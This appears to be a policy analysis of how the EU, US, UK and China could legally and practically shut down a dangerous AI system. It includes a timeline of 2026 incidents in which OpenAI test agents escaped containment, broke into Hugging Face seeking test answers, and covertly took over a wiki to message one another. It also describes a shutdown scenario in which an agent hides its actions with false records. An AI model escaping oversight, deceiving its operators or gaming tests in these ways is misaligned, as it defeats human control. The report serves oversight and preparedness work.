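The AI Office can enter the EU premises of a company whose system it supervises, order the company to explain the system and preserve data, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company disobeys. It can also issue ordinary product-safety orders for these systems. It cannot impose such daily penalties to enforce its requests about models. If a dangerous product is both a model and a system from the same company, officials would probably do better to act against the system.

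In earlier crises, national governments acted first and the EU followed. The Digital Omnibus makes it harder for governments to act first under the AI Act. A national authority that suspects a leading developer's AI agent of breaking the Act can now only ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. It would presumably answer much sooner if lives were at risk, but no rule obliges it to. A worried government would probably turn instead to its data-protection or cybersecurity laws, which it still enforces itself.

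### Thirty-six people

According to The Next Web, 36 people work in the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in that unit and 200 for the whole AI Act. They described the existing staff as exceptional but too few, and said it was nobody's job to watch the frontier of AI development.

In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Digital Omnibus then included a promise of "adequate resources" for the office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law provides no money. The AI Office and its outside evaluators have also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Officials who have never been able to test a model before an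 emergency will find it hard to judge it during one.

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays. A night desk with three specialists would therefore take nearly half the unit's staff. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, said of the Hugging Face breach that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

The procedural rules also suit routine work better than emergencies. A company must sign the documents it sends with a qualified electronic signature, and the Commission treats a file as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". The malware rule is sensible for legal correspondence but awkward if the best evidence of what an AI agent did is the malicious code it wrote. The Commission can arrange a direct data feed instead, and would be wise to agree on one with each large developer in advance.

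The AI Office also cannot decide alone. Under the definition that Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces, every reference to the AI Office legally means the Commission. The Commission would therefore decide whether to order the recall of a leading American model, and its president would almost certainly want to be consulted.

### Cyber law and the general crisis tools

Cybersecurity authorities would probably hear of a failure before the AI Office did. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, requires hospitals, energy suppliers, cloud companies and other important organisations to send a national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. They must do this even if they do not know that an AI system caused it. In the early warning, the organisation must state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may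 be affected. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that.

National cybersecurity authorities can also give binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy an incident, and in urgent cases they can do so without hearing the organisation first. This may be the most useful of these powers because it covers cloud companies and data centres. But generally only the country where such a company has its main European base can instruct it, so a government whose hospitals are failing might have to ask another government to issue the instruction. Many countries were also late in putting NIS2 into national law, and the Commission formally reprimanded 19 of them in May 2025.

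Data-protection authorities can act quickly as well. Organisations must tell them about most personal-data breaches within 72 hours, and the authorities can temporarily ban a company from processing personal data. For an AI service that handles patient records, such a ban amounts to a shutdown order in the authority's country.

Other EU arrangements mainly help authorities coordinate. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises, compares reports, develops a shared assessment of a large incident and advises political leaders, but it cannot issue orders. The cyber crisis blueprint, a non-binding recommendation that the Council adopted in June 2025, sets out how technical teams, EU-CyCLONe and ministers should work together. A government can also ask for help from a reserve of private security firms that the EU pays to be on standby.

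If a crisis grows beyond cybersecurity, the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency can activate the integrated political crisis response. This gives governments a shared information platform and regular meetings with the EU institutions and outside experts. It does not give them new powers or prevent them from acting separately. The presidency fully activated the response for Covid-19 on 2 March 2020, and France requisitioned its masks the next day.

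Two newer laws do create emergency powers, but for different problems. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can require very large platforms and search engines to respond to a serious threat to public security or health for up to three months, extendable once. It can act only after a board of national regulators recommends it, and the platforms choose the measures themselves. This power would suit a flood of AI-generated videos telling people to flee a city, but not an AI agent operating out of control in a hospital network.

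The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which contains the single market's "emergency mode", has applied since May 2026. It helps to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders, and lets the Commission ask companies to share information about scarce supplies or prioritise certain orders. If an AI failure destroyed thousands of computers, the law might help to replace them, but it gives authorities no power to switch off an AI system.

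The remaining option is Article 122, which the Council has used within days or weeks in earlier crises. The Council could try to use it to require cloud companies to disconnect a dangerous agent. The legal argument for this would be fairly strong if the agent had disrupted payments or energy supplies, but weaker if it had disrupted hospitals, because the main harm would be medical and Article 122 concerns the economy.

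### Hospitals in three countries

Suppose hospitals in Belgium, Croatia and Italy use the same AI agent to assign beds and order medicines. An American company built the agent on its own systemic-risk model and runs it on servers in a fourth EU country. One morning, the agent starts changing patient records and locking staff out of their accounts. Nobody knows whether it is malfunctioning or someone is directing it.

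The table assumes that the hospitals and the developer both realise within a few hours that the agent is involved.

| Body | 1 hour | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | See the failure and can disconnect the agent | Owe the cybersecurity authority an early warning | Owe it a fuller notification | Can decide whether to reconnect |
| National cybersecurity authorities | Know what hospitals tell them by phone; can already give urgent instructions | Have early warnings; the fourth country can instruct the cloud company | Have a first assessment of the damage and technical traces | Keep the same powers |
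| Data-protection authorities | Probably know nothing; can temporarily ban the use of patient data once they do | Same | Should have breach notices | Can maintain or lift a ban |
| National market surveillance authorities | Probably know nothing; cannot use the AI Act against this developer | Can ask the AI Office to act | Receive notice if the AI Office plans a withdrawal | May still be waiting for its answer |
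| AI Office | Has no report; can demand information if it hears of the incident | Can act urgently, if it has evidence | Should have the developer's report if the disruption is irreversible; can test the model | Should have all first reports; can order a recall but cannot yet fine |
| EU-CyCLONe | Can contact its members | Can compare national reports | Can advise ministers | Can continue to coordinate |
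| Council | Knows what governments and the press report | Its presidency can activate the crisis response | Ministers can meet and agree on a common line | Could have adopted a measure under Article 122 |

In the first hour, the hospitals and the developer can do more than any public authority. A hospital can disconnect from the agent without anyone's permission, but it may hesitate if its staff can no longer assign beds by hand. The developer can stop the agent for all its customers at once, including those for whom it still works properly. Its managers would have to weigh an immediate loss of business and possible claims from those customers against a danger they do not yet understand.

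By the end of the first day, authorities in three countries may have much of the evidence they need, but split between them. The Belgian warning might mention a software fault, the Croatian one a suspected attack and the Italian one a problem with a supplier. EU-CyCLONe and the national technical teams can connect the reports within hours if someone notices that they name the same product. The AI Office is not guaranteed a part in that exchange, since hospitals do not report to it. It may learn of the incident on Tuesday or only on Thursday, depending on whether an official in one of the cybersecurity authorities thinks to call it.

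The developer's two-day report is due on Thursday or Friday, unless the company considers the disruption reversible. If the agent has plainly broken into staff accounts, the company could instead treat the incident as a cyberattack and report the following week. The AI Office does not have to wait for the report, and could use the hospitals' evidence to order an urgent withdrawal of the agent and hear the company afterwards. This would be legally safer than an interim measure against the model, because product law clearly provides for it. It also would not affect the developer's other products.

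Changing one fact about the agent would put a different authority in charge. If a European software company had built the agent on the American developer's model, the three national market surveillance authorities could each ban it, and the AI Office would deal only with the underlying model. If the agent were part of a certified medical device, national authorities would remain responsible for the system even if one company had built both the system and the model. Officials can settle both points in advance by reading the hospitals' contracts. If they suspected that a foreign intelligence service was directing the agent, the incident would probably become a matter of national security, as with the damaged infrastructure in the Baltic Sea, and the AI Act does not cover national security.

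## What could other governments order, and could the order be carried out?

The developer in the hospital example is American, like most of the companies with the strongest models, so the US government could probably reach it sooner than the Commission could. But Congress has not passed a law for switching off a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the German broadcaster DW describes, is still a bill. For now, officials would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for wars, embargoes and power shortages.

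### Four American emergency laws

The table shows whether each of the four laws lawyers most often mention could be used to stop a model running today in a private American data centre.

| Law | Trigger | What the government can do | Could it stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | National emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | Only if there is a foreign link |
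| Defense Production Act | A need of "national defense", broadly defined | Put government contracts first and allocate services and facilities | Perhaps, on an untested reading |
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wired networks, war or the threat of war | Close communications facilities | No, but it might isolate it |
| Federal Power Act | Electricity shortage, or an attack on the grid | Direct how companies generate and deliver electricity | Probably not |

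The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most American sanctions. A president can declare the emergency it requires within hours by sending Congress a proclamation that names the laws to be used. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end it sooner, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The one-year limit has done little to stop emergencies from becoming entrenched, since presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979.

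The law's requirement of a foreign element is a bigger obstacle. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and ran it on rented American servers, the government could block the rental. But the law would not cover an American company's agent that malfunctions on the company's own servers in Ohio.

The Institute for Law & AI's legal memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the US government could in theory use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to order companies to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models, but calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use. No president has used the act's power to allocate resources since the Cold War. During the pandemic, the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators. To stop an AI agent, officials might try giving a government job priority on every server the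 agent occupies, which would push it off them. A cloud company could reasonably object that this has nothing to do with production.

Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act against Anthropic for the opposite purpose, to make it drop limits on how its models could be used. The extension then in force ran through September 2026, according to Lawfare, so using the act now depends on a further extension.

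Section 706 of the Communications Act, sometimes called the president's internet kill switch, lets a president "cause the closing of any facility or station for wire communications", as quoted in Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*. The president can close radio stations in any national emergency, but wired networks only during a war or the threat of one. Data centres are connected by cable, so the stricter condition probably applies to them.

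According to *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, a Senate committee wrote in 2010 that the president could use the section to "shut a network down". But the legal scholar Laura West argues that current law is "wholly inadequate" for isolating computers or parts of the internet after a massive cyberattack. West's reading seems safer for an AI failure that nobody has traced to a hostile state. Even a lawful order would only cut the model off from the outside and leave it running.

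The Department of Energy has mostly used its emergency powers to keep electricity flowing. In May 2025, it ordered a Michigan utility not to retire a power plant. *The President and the Power Grid* treats this order as part of a shift of authority from expert agencies to the president. More recently, the department has let grid operators tell data centres and other large users to switch to their own generators during heat waves, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Data centres can then keep their computers running without drawing power from the grid.

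A separate clause, added in 2015, lets the department issue orders for up to 15 days at a time if the president finds that an attack endangers the grid. The clause might cover an agent that was interfering with power stations, but it requires a "malicious act", and a malfunction may not count as one. It would not cover an agent that harmed only hospitals.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Brown University, 2026) that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. They accept that governments might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, but they worry more about lesser incidents, in which officials would hesitate.

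A president could also act first and defend the order later. Harry Truman did this in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful eight weeks later. An AI shutdown would probably have succeeded or failed long before a court ruled on it.

### The export order of June 2026

A US order issued under a non-emergency law has already taken leading AI models offline. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.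 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the department most likely relied on its export control rules. These let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to a model.

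Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the user receives only answers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law might not cover it. The government could reply that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That argument justifies a ban on all foreign use only if the model's filters fail to stop such answers, and Anthropic disputed that they do.

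Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so its case produced no ruling. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, did sue.

The US government can therefore take a model away from the public in an evening if the developer obeys. But export controls govern who may use a model. They did not require Anthropic to stop running Fable 5 for its American staff, and it is hard to see how they would apply to an agent acting without a user.

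### Reports and promises

Two American states have passed laws that at least require AI developers to report incidents to officials. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes both for comparison with Chinese rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report other critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027.

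California's 24-hour deadline is much shorter than the ten days the EU's Code of Practice allows after a death. Fines reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York. Neither law lets the state order a shutdown, so officials who received an alarming report would have to persuade the company, go to court or contact the federal government.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.) A company that ignored the accord would not be breaking any law. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum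 standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The safety teams could save time in an incident if officials know whom to call and those people have the authority to stop a model.

HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such arrangements are in practice. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited companies to submit models for government review before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model, even though Anthropic had given the government an early look at it. A developer that remembers this may well comply with an informal request during an incident, even if the law does not require it to.

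### Britain: broad powers that expire quickly

Britain has a much broader emergency law than the United States. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including overriding existing laws and requisitioning or destroying property. Ministers could use it to order every data centre in the country to disconnect a particular AI system.

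The trigger is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The act's definition of damage to human welfare suits an AI failure well because it includes loss of life, disruption of health services, transport or communications, and interruptions to the supply of money, food, water or energy. The cause need not be known, and the event may take place abroad. Ministers must also be satisfied that the need is urgent, that existing laws may be too slow or too weak, and that each measure is proportionate to the danger.

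The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if the formalities would cause serious delay. The government must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can also amend or cancel them. Approved regulations expire after 30 days at most, but ministers can start again with new ones.

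This seems a better design than Article 122. Ministers can act within hours, but they face a parliamentary vote soon afterwards, and a measure lapses if they do nothing. Courts can strike the regulations down, and ministers cannot use them to change the Human Rights Act.

The government did not use these powers for Covid-19. Parliament instead passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, and ministers said they had known about the problem early enough to legislate in the ordinary way. An AI failure that spread overnight would leave no time for that, so these powers might suit it better than they suited the pandemic.

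The act is less useful against an agent running abroad. If the agent ran on servers in Virginia, a minister could order British hospitals and internet companies to cut their connections to it, but could not make the owner of the servers turn it off. The penalty for disobeying emergency regulations is at most three months in prison or a fine, which may do little to deter a large foreign developer.

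### China: a response system without enough preparation

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally repair the damage. China has used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security as an area for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

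In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, AI companies should prepare before an emergency, monitor their models' inputs and outputs continuously, act quickly when something goes wrong and review their response afterwards.

Chinese authorities have strong legal powers to respond to an incident. In a public security emergency, local governments can take control of electricity supplies and equipment in an area. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary restrictions on network communications in a region if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them. If officials classed an AI failure as a public security emergency, they could probably cut off a data centre with far less legal difficulty than American officials would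 face.

Zhang and colleagues find that the main gaps are in the earlier phases. The AI guidelines are not binding. China requires companies to assess models before public release, but these checks mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. The rules do not require companies to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could evade its developer's control. Companies also don't have to decide in advance which results would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of thirteen Chinese developers, in which only three had published any results of risk evaluations.

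They recommend making both the tests and the advance commitments compulsory. They also suggest dedicated channels for reporting incidents, regular exercises, and cooperation between officials and computing providers to look for copies of an AI system that are spreading by themselves. They focus on prevention, so they say less about who would order a model stopped, and how.

That question may be hard to answer in China, even though its government is centralised. The Emergency Response Law makes the county where an event occurs responsible for the first response, which suits a flood better than an AI agent running in a dozen cities. A higher level of government takes over when an event crosses county boundaries, but someone must first notice that separate local failures have the same cause.

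### The six steps of a shutdown

Even a lawful order works only if the people who control the machines can carry it out. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps, from the most precise to the most disruptive, for stopping an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

| Step | Who must act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, and the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
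| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its access, voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | Nobody has a complete list of its accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has been compromised |
| 5. Force its disconnection from networks | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operators | Many private companies must act, and one missed connection is enough to defeat the effort |
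| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system can run abroad |

Private companies carry out the first four steps and most of the fifth. Governments can help by passing on warnings or obtaining court orders, but they usually have no staff who could do the work.

The paper's main example involves three companies. A developer licenses its model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased computers in a colocation data centre, a building where many businesses rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and feeds the firm false records that hide what it is doing.

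In this case, the developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gave it no operational control. The firm could shut it down, but its own records look normal. The data centre operator has physical control of the building but no particular reason to know what its tenants' software does. Each company might sincerely tell a regulator to speak to one of the others.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the early steps might fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the agent may have turned the developer's security systems against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. They warn that a capable system could bring about all four, for instance by deceiving the people who would have to give the order. Even without deception, I expect disagreement to cause much of the delay, since governments in the EU's crises often lost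 more time deciding what to do than deciding whether the law allowed it.

If the companies do not act, the authors think the realistic route is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a same-day temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order can last 14 days. American prosecutors have used court orders against malicious software before. In 2011, a judge let them take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop running the malware. In April 2021, another judge let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of computers without asking their owners first.

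These precedents are encouraging, but the 2021 order came more than a month after the attacks on Microsoft's email software became public, and the investigators knew exactly what they were looking for. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while the authorities worked through the legal process.

Forcing a data centre off the network would be slower still if officials had to issue a separate order to every internet carrier that serves it. It would help if data centre operators kept a current list of their outside connections and officials had a single contact who could cut all of those connections.

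### Backup power and other places to run

Cutting the electricity, which people often suggest as a simple last resort, might not shut down a data centre, because data centres are built to survive power cuts. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) describes how many of them monitor the grid for disturbances and switch automatically to their own power supplies. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres kept running after they lost their grid connection.

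The authorities would then have to wait for the backup supply to run out or send someone into the building to turn it off. Sending someone in would require the operator's cooperation or the police. But an operator willing to cooperate could have shut down the computers in the first place.

The agent may not be in one building either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so officials may know where a developer's largest data centres are without knowing which smaller ones could host a copy.

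Some copies of the agent will be in other countries. An American order would depend on a foreign government there, whose officials would need evidence and a legal basis before they could act. Even close allies might take days to get both. A hostile government might refuse, or might want the copy for itself. Colgan and colleagues say that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They consider it useful mainly against a moderately capable system on hardware that the authorities have identified.

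Openly released models, such as Kimi K3, are harder to stop because existing copies keep working whatever the developer does. According to the Institute for Law & AI, American export rules generally do not cover software that its maker has already published. Officials could ask websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to refuse to run them. These measures would stop many ordinary users and perhaps slow an agent that needed rented servers.

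### What else a shutdown would switch off

A shutdown may also do serious harm. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that government, defence and infrastructure increasingly depend on AI, so an interruption at a data centre can endanger vital national functions. In the paper's example, cutting power to the colocation centre would threaten not only the agent but every other tenant's service. One of those tenants might run software for an ambulance service.

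Disconnecting many data centres at once could also endanger the grid, because operators have to keep supply and demand in balance. Mike Bryson of PJM, the largest American grid operator, told the Wall Street Journal that an earlier sudden loss of demand had "caused concern", and that he worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. Officials would have to coordinate the disconnection of several large sites with the grid operator, which would take time.

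The June 2026 order against Anthropic did some of this harm. The government wanted to keep a tool for finding software vulnerabilities away from attackers, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders, who lost the same tool. The shutdown also angered Europeans, who had no say in the decision. A foreign hospital that relies on an American model could lose it with 90 minutes' notice because of a danger unrelated to medicine.

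More precise orders would reduce this harm, but companies need to build the systems to carry them out beforehand. The Commerce Department's letter did not cover American users, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no system for telling them apart from other users and could not build one in 90 minutes.

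## How did governments respond to the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026?

In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreigners' access to two models because of what attackers might do with them. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into another company on their own, and no government appears to have ordered any action in response. By September, officials also faced the news that OpenAI agents had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki. The companies and the European Commission have published enough about the two cases to measure most of the delays in days.

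### Ten days from break-in to explanation

During internal tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the tests. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

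Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company released on 26 August with a full technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet against the rules | About 6 weeks before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal security incident after an outage | 6 days before |
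| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| About 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 2 to 5 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public | 5 |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the breach | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 |
| 31 July | Commission officials discuss the breach with reporters | 20 |
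| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | 22 |

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in. The team that noticed the internet access in late May also saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand what was happening. They closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways out. A report to a regulator in late May would have left about six weeks to act. But the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, so probably no law required such a report.

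Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days because its AI-based monitoring software connected several suspicious signals. When the company tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI models refused to process the attacker's commands because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. A public cybersecurity agency could face the same filters during an incident and would benefit from having such a model ready.

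The analysis did not reveal whose agents they were. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. During those days, investigators had a complaint about a skilled autonomous attacker that could have belonged to a criminal gang, a foreign state or an AI company. DW reports that Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue later said on X that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. That suspicion would hardly have helped European officials determine whether they were dealing with an accident or a security matter.

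OpenAI found the connection only after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, the agents were still active and gained control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI's reporting period under the Code of Practice probably began on 20 July. The company went public one day later, ten days after the break-in.

### The first two weeks

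The US government reacted quickly but did little. Revell (2026) reported on 23 July, in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, that the White House was monitoring the incident. The same day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026).

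Two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. The Next Web described the bill in an article published before 2 August, so Lieu and Moran introduced it at most 11 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

On 4 August, the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) relayed a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. An unnamed official said only that the administration was weighing several proposals. The breach added to an existing debate, since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a proposal for an oversight body on 14 July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

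OpenAI had already delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, DW reports. One of the models that took part in the incidents was GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A government review before release would not normally cover such a model.

The European Commission seems to have learned of the incidents shortly before the public did. On 31 July, its officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to a wire report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its models on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, so the Commission probably learned of OpenAI's involvement at most a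 day before the public.

Brando Benifei's complaint about learning of the breach from a company blog is compatible with this if the Commission did not pass the news on to the Parliament. Some members of the Parliament had signed an open letter that July with think tanks and dozens of AI experts. The letter urged the AI Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arose, without waiting for harm.

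A Commission official said on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". It could not have done so in the first 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, because the AI Office did not yet have enforcement powers.

OpenAI carried out the only shutdown itself. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, OpenAI also paused development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks (*OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). A regulator with full powers could hardly have required a much broader halt, but it might have sent someone to check that every agent had stopped.

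### The agents on the German-language wiki

The second case became public after the first, although it began earlier. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took over a dormant wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). For about two months, they used it to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts.

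Outside researchers found the posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning its agents had pursued aims their developers did not intend. It also promised to publish a framework for disclosing such incidents within weeks.

Reuters had already established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the takeover weeks before the company said anything. The exact date they learned of it is not public, and it is unclear how they found out, since none of the monitoring in place caught it. The researchers may have contacted OpenAI before they published, or the company may have come across the wiki while investigating the Hugging Face breach.

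On 7 September, two days after OpenAI's confirmation, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from the company. He refused to say when. OpenAI might have sent the report promptly in August, with only the public left waiting, or it might have sent it when the story was about to break.

Even with a date, it would be hard to say whether the report was late. The deadlines in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, depend on the kind of damage, but the agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. A loss of control without damage does not clearly fall under any of these deadlines, although a regulator may want to be warned about it.

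A third incident suggests that reporting depends heavily on the company's judgement. On 11 September, researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software components, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. By contrast, OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face breach before going public and reported the wiki incident on an undisclosed date. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

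### Questions in August, more questions in October

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August, 24 days after the powers began and 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

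These requests may not have gone to OpenAI at all. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to it. It made some sense to start with the companies that had volunteered the least information. But the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer to a formal request, so such a request would have given it more reliable information than a conversation.

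On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Unlike the earlier threat against TikTok Lite, the warning included no product, condition or date, so OpenAI could not have complied with it. More usefully, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, by then had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

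The Commission asked about the break-ins themselves only in October, about 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. On about 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen then told a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

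By early December the Commission had announced no measure against OpenAI over either incident. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Any investigation would open at least 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Press accounts of the possible investigations mention the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three break-ins but not the wiki, so it is unclear whether the Commission is still pursuing that case.

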